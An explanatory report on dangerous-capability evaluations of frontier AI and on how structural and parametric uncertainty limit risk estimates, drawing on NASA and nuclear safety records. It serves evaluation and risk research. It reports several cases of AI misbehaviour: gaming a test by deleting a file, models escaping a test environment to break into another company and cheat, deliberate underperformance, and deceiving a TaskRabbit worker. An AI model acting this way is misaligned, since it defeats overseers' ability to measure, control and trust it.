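# Structural and parametric uncertainty in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

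## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation test?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make a serious harm feasible or easier, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone build a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their most advanced models, as do government institutes and independent laboratories when the companies give them access. The results influence whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with what protections. Risk analysts use the term "parametric uncertainty" for doubt about the quantities in such an assessment, such as how often a model succeeds at a task or how much its help would speed up an attacker. Structural uncertainty is doubt about what the assessment should include, and it arises here because evaluators mostly write tests for dangers they have already thought of.

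Dangerous-capability evaluations test frontier models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) loosely defines these as models that come close to or exceed the average ability of the most capable existing models, and that differ from other models in scale, design or the resulting mix of abilities. These abilities emerge from training and are not programmed one by one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers therefore do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then.

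*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts an AI system's skill, however impressive, as a dangerous capability only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. It uses the image of a ladder below a gate. A state, a criminal gang or a lone amateur already has some of the rungs, which stand for money, expertise, equipment and access, and the AI system adds more. The same model may therefore matter much more to a trained biologist with a laboratory than to a novice without one.

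### Four steps, and one example

Evaluators usually combine many tests into an evaluation suite, which is meant to inform one particular decision about risk. Barnett and Thiergart describe the design in four steps. Evaluators list the ways the system could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for each one, try to get the model to do those tasks, and trigger an agreed action if it succeeds.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example that fits this scheme. A decision maker must decide whether developers may deploy a new AI system, and worries that it could enable programmers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure, such as water or power supplies.

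An evaluation begins with a threat model, a description of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what help from the AI system. In the example, the decision maker cares about the coming year, one jurisdiction, and insiders, meaning programmers whom the infrastructure operators already employ. Each of these choices narrows what the evaluators need to test. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plant, they don't need a scenario about one. An insider can already program and knows the workplace, so they also drop general programming and gathering information about a target from outside. They keep the skill an insider probably lacks, which is moving from one machine to others on the network while keeping harmful code running. Gekker and colleagues concede that listing every threat model beforehand is often unfeasible, and recommend starting with a reasonable list and refining it.

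Evaluators can't let a model attack a real water company, so they next need a proxy task, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one. For the insider, this could be an attack on a mock network with the same security products that real operators must install. Cheaper proxies include capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, and benchmarks made up of multiple-choice questions.

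How much a proxy test reveals about a capability depends on how closely it resembles the real task. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test geography, but they provide different kinds of evidence. In biology, CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that using mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. At least for those models, writing a protocol was a poor proxy for carrying out laboratory work.

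Proxies can also fail in ways their designers did not foresee. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that awarded points for output that matched the contents of a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, returned nothing, and earned a nearly perfect score. Another model passed a challenge by printing the contents of a file it had never opened, evidently because the challenge had been in its training data.

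The third step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or computing time. Without the right instructions, a model can fail at a task it is able to do. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could improve its performance significantly. Evaluators also try to switch off the model's safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent or limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking those requests with filters, and restricting who has access.

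In the insider example, adequate elicitation would mean testing a version of the model that does not refuse, and giving it the tools and time that a determined employee could. Even then, a success is stronger evidence that the model has the capability than a failure is that it lacks it. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI calls any one-time elicitation of a frontier model "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation techniques keep improving.

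A recent test shows the second and third steps on a larger scale. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. It also cautions that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore strong evidence that the model can attack a network without human help, but much weaker evidence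 about how it would fare against a company with active defenders. The models could choose how to attack, but the evaluators chose the goal, so the results are about network intrusion specifically.

The last step turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a capability threshold, the level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In the insider example, the threshold could be that the system succeeds in 10% of attempts to write code that spreads through the network and does damage. Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to set such thresholds while they design the suite, because arguing over them does far more harm once the results are in. They also want evaluators to use the threat model to explain why reaching the threshold would make the feared event more likely.

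The agreed action need not be a ban. In September, InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that OpenAI had placed a model at the Critical threshold for the first time, after expert-led testing in which GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) described another kind of response, in which the company released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

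If the model fails the proxy tasks, no action follows. Barnett and Thiergart point out the unstated inference that because evaluators could not get the model to perform the tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is therefore safe to deploy. This inference holds only if the list of threats was complete, the proxies were sound and the elicitation was thorough.

The same paper describes a variant for models that do not exist yet. Evaluators identify *precursor* capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and test current models for them. If a precursor appears, the developer stops development or deployment until it has taken adequate precautions. This works only if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability, in time and computing power, is large enough for someone to notice the precursor first.

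### What a model can do and what it tends to do

So far this section has covered capability, meaning what a model can do. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb for combining the two, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it does not behave as intended.

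A test's name does not reliably show whether it measures capability or propensity. Gekker and colleagues use "safety evaluation" for tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the same phrase for tests of propensity, which measure whether the model did the right thing with a given input.

One set of tests often covers both capability and propensity. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One version had no biological safeguards, which suits a test of capability. Across its benchmarks, SecureBio found the model highly capable, but not distinctly more so than earlier models. Its most consequential finding was about propensity. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for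 help in evading screening, whereas previous models had refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set.

Dangerous skill and disobedience can occur separately, because a skilled model can do harm by obeying a malicious user, and a disobedient one may lack the skill to do much damage. Both were present in an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, which CSIS summarises. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The evaluators set out to measure a skill and also found that the models would use it where nobody had asked them to. Developers now try to train models to be skilled and to stay within their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a product announcement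 from November 2026, presents a model for finding exploitable flaws that also stays within the scope its users set.

A model's propensities can also undermine a capability test. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model might deliberately underperform, in which case a low score would reveal little about its capabilities.

### From a 2023 proposal to routine practice

Shevlane and 20 co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes made the general case for these evaluations in 2023. Developers then already tested models for bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text. Very few tests covered what the paper called extreme risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shevlane and colleagues wanted results to inform decisions about training and security as well as release, and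 thought sufficiently worrying results should delay or pause a training run.

ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release for the ability to spread copies of themselves and gather resources. As part of this, it used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the paper was written, Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model had to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word. The paper gives a non-exhaustive list of nine dangerous capabilities, ranging from cyber-offence and weapons acquisition to political strategy. It intentionally excludes harms that depend especially on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them.

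"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023) calls evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and lists "unknown threat models" among its limits. The paper says "it is difficult to anticipate all the different plausible pathways to extreme risk", and predicts that this will be harder with highly capable models, which could devise their own strategies. It recommends covering as many plausible threat models as possible, monitoring how models behave after release, and writing new evaluations in response to what is found.

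By late 2026, dangerous-capability evaluations are routine at the leading companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate chapter for each category of danger the company tracks, with evaluations matched to particular thresholds, and further chapters on threat modelling and safeguards. Outside testers also take part, but on short schedules. SecureBio, for example, first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the model's release. The tests are no longer only a check before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

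A developer now has to argue that its list of threats is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its case on misaligned models into numbered claims, and the seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

The insider example shows why that claim matters. Its suite has no task that tests gathering information about a target from outside, because an employee doesn't need to do this. A model could be superb at it without any score in the suite reflecting that. Better proxies, more elicitation or a lower threshold would not help, because they all work on the list that the first step produced. In this case the decision maker left the threat out knowingly. If nobody had thought of the threat, the results would have the same gap, but there would be no record that anything was missing.

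## What is the difference between parametric and structural uncertainty?

A definition of risk from the early days of nuclear safety analysis shows where a gap like this one lies. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers make up a table. Each row holds one scenario with its probability and its consequence, and the risk is the whole set of these rows, or "triplets":

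R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability, xᵢ is the damage it would do, and N is the number of scenarios on the list. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent mishap.

One row for the insider example in the previous section might read as follows, with invented numbers. A programmer at a water company uses the AI system to write code that spreads through the network and stops the pumps (s). This has a 1% probability (p) of happening in the coming year and would leave 100,000 people without water for two days (x).

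Parametric uncertainty is doubt about the values of p and x. For example, the 1% might be 3%, or the outage might last a week. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which rows belong in the table and how the events in them connect. An analyst can't fix a missing row by correcting the numbers in the existing ones.

Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether reaching inside was risky, he would have said no. He may have estimated the ordinary dangers of mailboxes very well, but his list of dangers did not include a snake.

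A list of scenarios can also look complete but have gaps, because each scenario is a category. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of "pipe break", which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Similarly, "insider attack on a water company" covers both stopping the pumps and quietly changing the chemical dosing. Analysts who thought only of the pumps would estimate p and x for part of the category and believe they had covered all of it.

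### Randomness, parameters, models and omissions

Parametric and structural uncertainty are both kinds of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Risk analysts distinguish this from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (Dent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a coin. No experiment or analysis can reduce the uncertainty about how a single toss will land, but further tosses can help to settle whether the coin is fair.

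GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on a simulated company network, described in the previous section, leave both parametric and structural uncertainty. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of only 78% would still succeed 12 out of 12 times in about one set of attempts in 20. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 100%. This uncertainty is parametric, and more attempts would reduce it. More attempts on the same network would not show whether the model could succeed against companies with active defenders. That uncertainty is structural because it concerns how success on the test relates to real-world harm.

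Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) divide epistemic uncertainty more finely in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as NUREG-1855. The guidance covers probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which are large models of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident at a nuclear plant.

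In their scheme, parameter uncertainty is doubt about the model's input values, such as how often a pump fails or an operator makes a mistake. Engineers express it as a probability distribution for each value and carry these distributions through the calculation.

Model uncertainty arises when engineers could represent part of a nuclear plant in several ways and have no consensus on which is right. For example, they may not know how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave once cooling stops, or whether a certain emergency requires one working pump or two. One source of this uncertainty is data that engineers collected under conditions that differ from those of the accident, and AI evaluators have the same problem with every proxy task.

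Completeness uncertainty concerns risks that the model leaves out. Some of these omissions are known. A plant may have no earthquake model, or its engineers may leave out fires started by earthquakes because they lack the resources to analyse them. Other omissions are unknown because nobody has recognised that the failure could happen. Drouin and colleagues remark that incompleteness is strictly a limit on the model's scope rather than an uncertainty. It creates uncertainty about the full range of risks.

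Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, trace this three-part scheme to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s. Other fields classify uncertainty differently. One scheme from ecology counts even randomness as epistemic, on the grounds that processes look random only because we know too little about them. Bensi and colleagues also point out that parameter uncertainty generally depends on a specific model. The reliability of an error bar on a pump's failure rate is therefore limited by the reliability of the model of the plant around it.

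From here on, "structural uncertainty" covers model uncertainty and completeness uncertainty together. In the insider evaluation, the categories would look like this:

| Kind of doubt | Example |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Whether one particular attempt to spread code through the network succeeds |
| Parameter uncertainty | How often such attempts succeed on average |
| Model uncertainty | Whether success on the mock network carries over to a real one |
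| Completeness uncertainty (known omission) | Attackers from outside the company, whom the decision maker left out on purpose |
| Completeness uncertainty (unknown omission) | Nobody can fill in this cell in advance |

### Two pathways and a missing third

Suppose an analyst knows of two ways a new AI system could cause a particular disaster in the coming year. The two are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. The analyst thinks one has a probability between 0.5% and 2%, and the other between 1% and 3%. The total is between 1.5% and 5%, and the width of that range is parametric uncertainty.

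The analyst collects more data on both pathways, and the range for the total narrows to 2.8–3.2%. But the model omits a third pathway, which has a probability of 4% and cannot occur together with either of the other two. The true total is therefore about 7%, outside both the narrowed range and the wider one the analyst started with.

The new data gave accurate probabilities for the two pathways they covered, but couldn't reveal the third because none of the data were about it. The analyst's estimate is still wrong, but the analyst is now confident in it. If a company had promised to add safeguards whenever the risk might be as high as 5%, the first estimate would have led it to act. The second, more precise estimate would have led it to do nothing, although the true risk was above 5% all along.

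### Why averaging and fitting do not fill the gap

Analysts who are unsure which model is right can use several at once. In Bayesian model averaging, they give each candidate a weight equal to its probability in light of the data, and then average the candidates' predictions:

p(Δ | y) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) × p(Mₖ | y)

In this formula, Δ is the quantity of interest, y is the data, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the candidate models. The weights add up to 100%, so a model that isn't among the candidates gets no weight.

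*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) explains that Bayesian model averaging suits cases where one of the candidate models is true. If none is, the weight moves to the single candidate closest to the truth as data accumulate.

A statistician can quickly become almost certain of a false model when the true one is not among those considered. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the statistician considers only two models, one with 50% heads and one with 60%, and gives them equal weight at the start. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the 60% model is about 430 times as probable as the 50% model and has 99.8% of the weight, even though it is false.

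Yao and colleagues recommend stacking when none of the candidate models is true. Stacking weights the candidates so that their combination best predicts data points left out of the fitting. This usually works better, but it still only mixes the candidates, and no mixture of 50% and 60% will predict 70%. If one model of the AI disaster gives a risk of 3% and a rival gives 4%, every weighted average of them is between 3% and 4%. The average also leaves out the third pathway if both models do.

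Nuclear engineers seldom average models in this way. Drouin and colleagues report that engineers typically choose one modelling approach, and the guidance asks them to check whether a credible alternative would change the decision. This check is sensible, but it covers only the alternatives that someone has thought of.

More data can also push a model's parameters towards the wrong values. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to allow for this. In its simplest form, it treats each measurement z as the sum of three parts:

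z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

The first part, η(x, θ), is what the model predicts under conditions x if its parameters have the values θ. The second, δ(x), is the model discrepancy, the gap between the model and reality that would remain even if the parameters were right. The last, ε, is measurement error.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) showed what can go wrong when analysts ignore the discrepancy. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) describes their example, a simple machine that turns effort into work. Without losses, the machine would produce 0.65 units of work per unit of effort. Friction and other losses reduce this, and matter more as effort increases. A statistician who ignores these losses fits a straight line to the measurements and reads the machine's efficiency from its slope.

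With 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is 0.562, with a margin of uncertainty of 0.029. With 91 measurements, the estimate is 0.571 and the margin is 0.012. The true value is 0.65, which is three margins from the first estimate and more than six from the second. With unlimited data, the estimate would settle at 0.565 with no apparent uncertainty. If the statistician measured at efforts between 2 and 6 instead, it would settle at 0.529, although the true value is the same. *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) repeats the exercise with 500 measurements, and the estimate again converges to a wrong value.

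Adding the discrepancy term helps only in part. When Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan represented it as a flexible unknown curve, the estimate of the efficiency became much less certain, which was an improvement, but it still missed 0.65. For any efficiency, some discrepancy curve makes the fit perfect, so the measurements alone cannot separate the two. Predictions became accurate within the range of efforts measured but remained poor beyond it.

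O'Hagan's remedy is to use better prior knowledge of what the model leaves out. Here the statistician could specify that the losses are zero at zero effort and grow with effort. This is difficult in realistic models, and *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) still calls describing the discrepancy "a central challenge". Evaluators who use scores on mock networks to judge the danger to real ones are also predicting outside the range of their measurements, so they need independent knowledge of how mock and real networks differ.

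### How much a structural error can change an estimate

*Modeling and Assessment of IoT Supply Chain Security Risks* (Kieras, Farooq and Zhu, 2020) compares the two kinds of error in internet-connected systems whose components come from many suppliers, any of which could be malicious or be hacked. It defines structural uncertainty as uncertainty about which components are in the model, which links connect them, or whether a component fails when *any* of the parts it depends on fails or only when *all* of them do.

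Their example is an invented system of 25 components, each with a 5% chance of a security failure. The correct model gives a 40.3% risk that the whole system fails. They then introduced errors on purpose:

| Error in the model | Computed risk |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| Component c left out, with everything beneath it | 9.8% |
| Component f left out, with everything beneath it | 40.7% |
| "Any" mistaken for "all" at component c | 14.4% |
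| "All" mistaken for "any" at component b | 54.3% |
| Every probability 10% too high | 43.4% |
| Every probability 50% too high | 54.5% |

Ten of the 25 components can each bring down the system on their own. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is nearly the whole risk. Eight of those ten are component c and parts beneath it, so overlooking c leaves out all eight and greatly lowers the computed risk. Overlooking component f has little effect because f can contribute to a system failure only if several other parts fail too. Leaving it out even raises the computed risk slightly, since fewer parts then have to fail together.

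Kieras and colleagues conclude that analysts should usually put structure before precise probabilities, especially for components near the top of the system. Their results support a weaker version of this advice. They used a single invented system and tested errors of only 50%, but experts could easily misjudge the probability of a rare event by a factor of two or ten. If every component had a 10% chance of failure instead of 5%, their formula would give a total risk of about 66%. That is an increase of 25 percentage points, nearly as large as the 31-point change from leaving out component c. The study does show that one omission can outweigh moderate errors in every probability at once, and that analysts can't easily tell which omission will do so without working through the structure.

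Kieras and colleagues also made a structural choice by listing components instead of attacks, which is relevant to tests built around named threats. Security analysts often model attacks as chains of events, but a supplier who acts in secret can do almost anything to a component, and Kieras and colleagues saw no clear principle for listing all the attacks.

A forum essay by a modeller with a background in health economics changed the structure of an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. It started from a 2021 model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which calculates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six things that must all happen for an out-of-control AI system to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's model leaves out time, and in particular the chance that researchers solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) before the catastrophe would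 have happened.

The essay turned the calculation into a race between AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and unrelated catastrophes such as a pandemic, in which whichever comes first decides the outcome. The dates and probabilities came from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. Their median date was between 2054 and 2057 for an AI catastrophe and 2060 for a solution, so a model that used only the medians would always put the solution too late. But about a fifth of the responses put the solution first. The essay's model drew dates from all the responses, so the events could happen in any order, while the probabilities of the separate steps stayed at their averages. The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

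The 6.7% figure is itself uncertain, because some of the survey questions were ambiguous and the new model assumes that researchers solve alignment completely and in one step. Part of the fall also came from worlds in which another catastrophe happened first, so that part is not reassuring. Still, the example shows that correcting a model's structure can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Other criticisms of the same model imply a higher estimate. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, objected in 2022 that requiring six things to go wrong makes catastrophe look unlikely. An analyst could equally treat catastrophe as the default and ask how many things have to go right to prevent it.

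The direction of the error depends on what is missing. Adding a separate pathway to harm, as in the example with three pathways, can only raise the total, while adding a safeguard or an event that could happen first can lower it. A list of threats that omits only other threats therefore understates the risk.

### Does the distinction hold up?

The race also shows how closely structural and parametric uncertainty can be connected. Letting events happen in any order was a structural change, but it made a difference only because people disagreed about the dates, which are parameters.

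Drouin and colleagues concede that "it can be argued that no precise distinction exists" between parameter and model uncertainty when changing a parameter amounts to a subtle change in the form of the model. Analysts can often turn a structural question into a parametric one. In the pathway example, they could write the total risk as p₁ + p₂ + q, where q is the probability of a third pathway. The original model is the special case in which q is zero, so the question of whether a third pathway exists becomes a question of how large q is.

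Yao and colleagues would ideally handle competing models through continuous model expansion, which means building a larger model that contains the separate candidates as special cases. The statistician with the coin could replace the two candidate models with a single parameter, the share of heads, and let it take any value from 0% to 100%. The same 100 tosses would then give an estimate of 70%.

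Structural uncertainty differs from parametric uncertainty even if an omitted pathway is treated as a parameter set to zero, because evidence can raise a low probability but not a probability of zero. Under Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the earlier probability is zero, the result is zero whatever the evidence. An analyst who gave the third pathway even a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing could learn from evidence that it did, but one who left it out would have to go back and change the model first.

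Someone has to think of the third pathway to change it, because a parameter can only represent an alternative that someone has thought of. The larger model of the coin has a parameter for every possible bias, but none for a trickster who swaps the coin halfway through. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row for everything else, which would assign a number to such omissions but would not give evaluators a task to build.

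The line between parameter and model uncertainty is therefore partly a matter of convenience, and analysts can move many questions across it. They can also turn a known omission, such as the outside attackers in the insider example, into a parameter by adding a row and estimating its probability. But the methods in NUREG-1855 for parameters and models only work on things an engineer has written down, so for failures nobody has recognised, the guidance relies on measures outside the calculation, such as safety margins.

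Whether an omission is unknown also depends on who made the list. A man in Los Angeles did not know there was a snake in his mailbox, but the people who put it there did. Similarly, a second group of analysts may be able to list a pathway that the first group missed.

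## How much risk have past analyses left out?

Operating a system can reveal risks that a list of scenarios missed, and NASA has an unusually full record of such risks from the Space Shuttle. The Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011 and lost two crews. In 1986, hot gas leaked past the O-rings (rubber seals) in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and the fuel tank ruptured during launch. In 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch.

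Early estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk differed enormously. When the Shuttle began flying, managers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100, according to the space news site collectSPACE. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists two formal studies from the same period. In 1982 the J. H. Wiggins Company used engineering judgement to estimate the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax relied more on data and estimated it at about 1 in 35.

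After the Columbia accident, NASA built a much fuller probabilistic risk assessment, which covered equipment failures, leaks, debris strikes, structural failures and human error. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) used this model to recompute the risk of earlier flights. It adjusted the model to match the Shuttle's design at the time of each important flight, but kept everything NASA had learned since. It calculated that the first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew.

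| Early estimate | Risk per flight | Recomputed risk (1 in 12) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | about 8,300 |
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 80 to 830 |
| Engineers | about 1 in 100 | about 8 |
| Weatherwax | about 1 in 35 | about 3 |

Weatherwax may have come closest because failure records include failures of every kind, whether or not an analyst would have listed them.

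The recomputed figures could be somewhat too high. collectSPACE gives the risk on flights leading up to the Challenger accident as 1 in 10 per flight. At that rate, the 24 safe flights before the accident had only about an 8% chance. NASA may have been lucky, or analysts who knew about both accidents may have overcorrected.

Hamlin also found that the risk fell in steps. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. Later, NASA followed a federal directive to stop using Freon when applying foam to the fuel tank. More foam came loose as a result, and the total risk rose by about 80%.

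### Was it omission?

The multiples in the table reflect both omitted risks and optimistic estimates. Benjamin and colleagues tried to isolate what even a careful analyst would have missed. In Hamlin's model, they lowered the probabilities of the two kinds of accident that destroyed Challenger and Columbia to their present-day values, as if neither accident had happened. The recomputed risk was about five times this reduced model's estimate just before Challenger's last flight, and about three times by the 87th flight. The method relies on a guess that an analyst in 1986 would have given booster failures and foam strikes the low probabilities that NASA reached only after fixing those problems.

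Even the factor of five doesn't measure missing scenarios, because engineers knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, these scenarios were in the table, but their probabilities were much too low. Benjamin and colleagues call such risks "underappreciated" and count them together with unknown ones. They blame overconfidence after a run of successes, and a model of foam damage that nobody had validated across the full range of flight conditions. Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, traces the problem to a decision during the Apollo programme to avoid realistic risk analysis because the public might react badly.

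Nuclear reactors provide better evidence that analyses have actually left out risk. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first detailed risk assessment of its kind, predicted one core melt in every 20,000 years of operation for a US reactor. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, about four times the predicted rate.

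Benjamin and colleagues trace two of the three accidents to things analysts had left out. The accident at Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, which the 1975 study had not considered. At Chernobyl, operators took the kind of harmful actions that risk analyses did not then cover. Without these two accidents, the rate would be about one in 15,000, close to the prediction.

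Three accidents are too few to determine the size of the gap. If the predicted rate was correct, the chance of three or more in that time was about 4%, so bad luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The comparison also applies a prediction about US reactors to reactors worldwide, including Chernobyl's, which had a Soviet design.

### Rockets, aircraft and the recommended margins

Benjamin and colleagues express their results as the ratio of total risk to known risk. A ratio of 5 means that the unknown and underappreciated risks together are four times as large as the known risk.

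| System | Total risk ÷ known risk, early in service |
|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | about 10 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | about 6 |
| Space Shuttle | about 5 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| US Army helicopters, missiles and other systems | about 3 |
| Delta rocket | about 1 |

Most of the rockets had never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the ratio from the launch record. They attributed the steep early fall in failures to the discovery of hidden faults, and the slower decline afterwards to progress on known risks. Atlas, for example, had its first ten failures within 19 flights. Delta started with a ratio of about 1 because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches.

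The figures for hydro-mechanical devices and army systems come from studies of how reliability improves with use. Early risks were up to 12 times the mature level in one study and up to 6 times in the other. Benjamin and colleagues halved both figures to allow for better technology, because the Shuttle's known risks had improved by a similar amount.

Selection may bias cases like these, since people study the Shuttle and Chernobyl because of their accidents. The launch record as a whole is less prone to this bias. Across 19 rocket families, 28% of each family's first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches, again a factor of four. Selection can also make risk look lower than it was. If NASA had retired the Shuttle after 24 flights, people would remember it as safe, although its risk was about 10% per flight by Hamlin's figures.

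From these cases and a review of the safety literature, Benjamin and colleagues find that hidden risk tends to be large when the interfaces between parts of a system are complicated or when a design is pushed beyond what its makers understand. Management also matters, particularly when cost outranks safety, when information does not flow upwards, or when nobody oversees how different suppliers' work fits together. For example, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation had used metric units and another imperial ones. Benjamin and colleagues give special weight to pressure from overly optimistic schedules and budgets.

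They recommend that engineers add a margin to the calculated risk of a new system, and suggest its size from these conditions:

| Margin, as a multiple of known risk | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or equivalent uses, with risk levelled off | Mature rockets |
| About 1 | New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, no significantly new technology | Delta |
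| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and open management | The Shuttle, had the post-Columbia improvements existed from the start |
| About 4 | The same novelty and pressure, with cost or schedule at least level with safety and a hierarchical management | The Shuttle as it was |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, technology well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz and Molniya |

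The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a margin works. If the known risks give a 1% chance of losing a crew, and the total risk in similar past projects was five times the known risk, engineers should expect a total risk of 5%, which includes a margin of four percentage points.

The margin is a multiple rather than a fixed amount because Benjamin and colleagues expect work on known risks to reduce hidden ones too. For example, after the loss of Columbia, astronauts began to inspect the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the same inspection could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But they add that this holds only for broad protections, not for a fix aimed at one chain of events.

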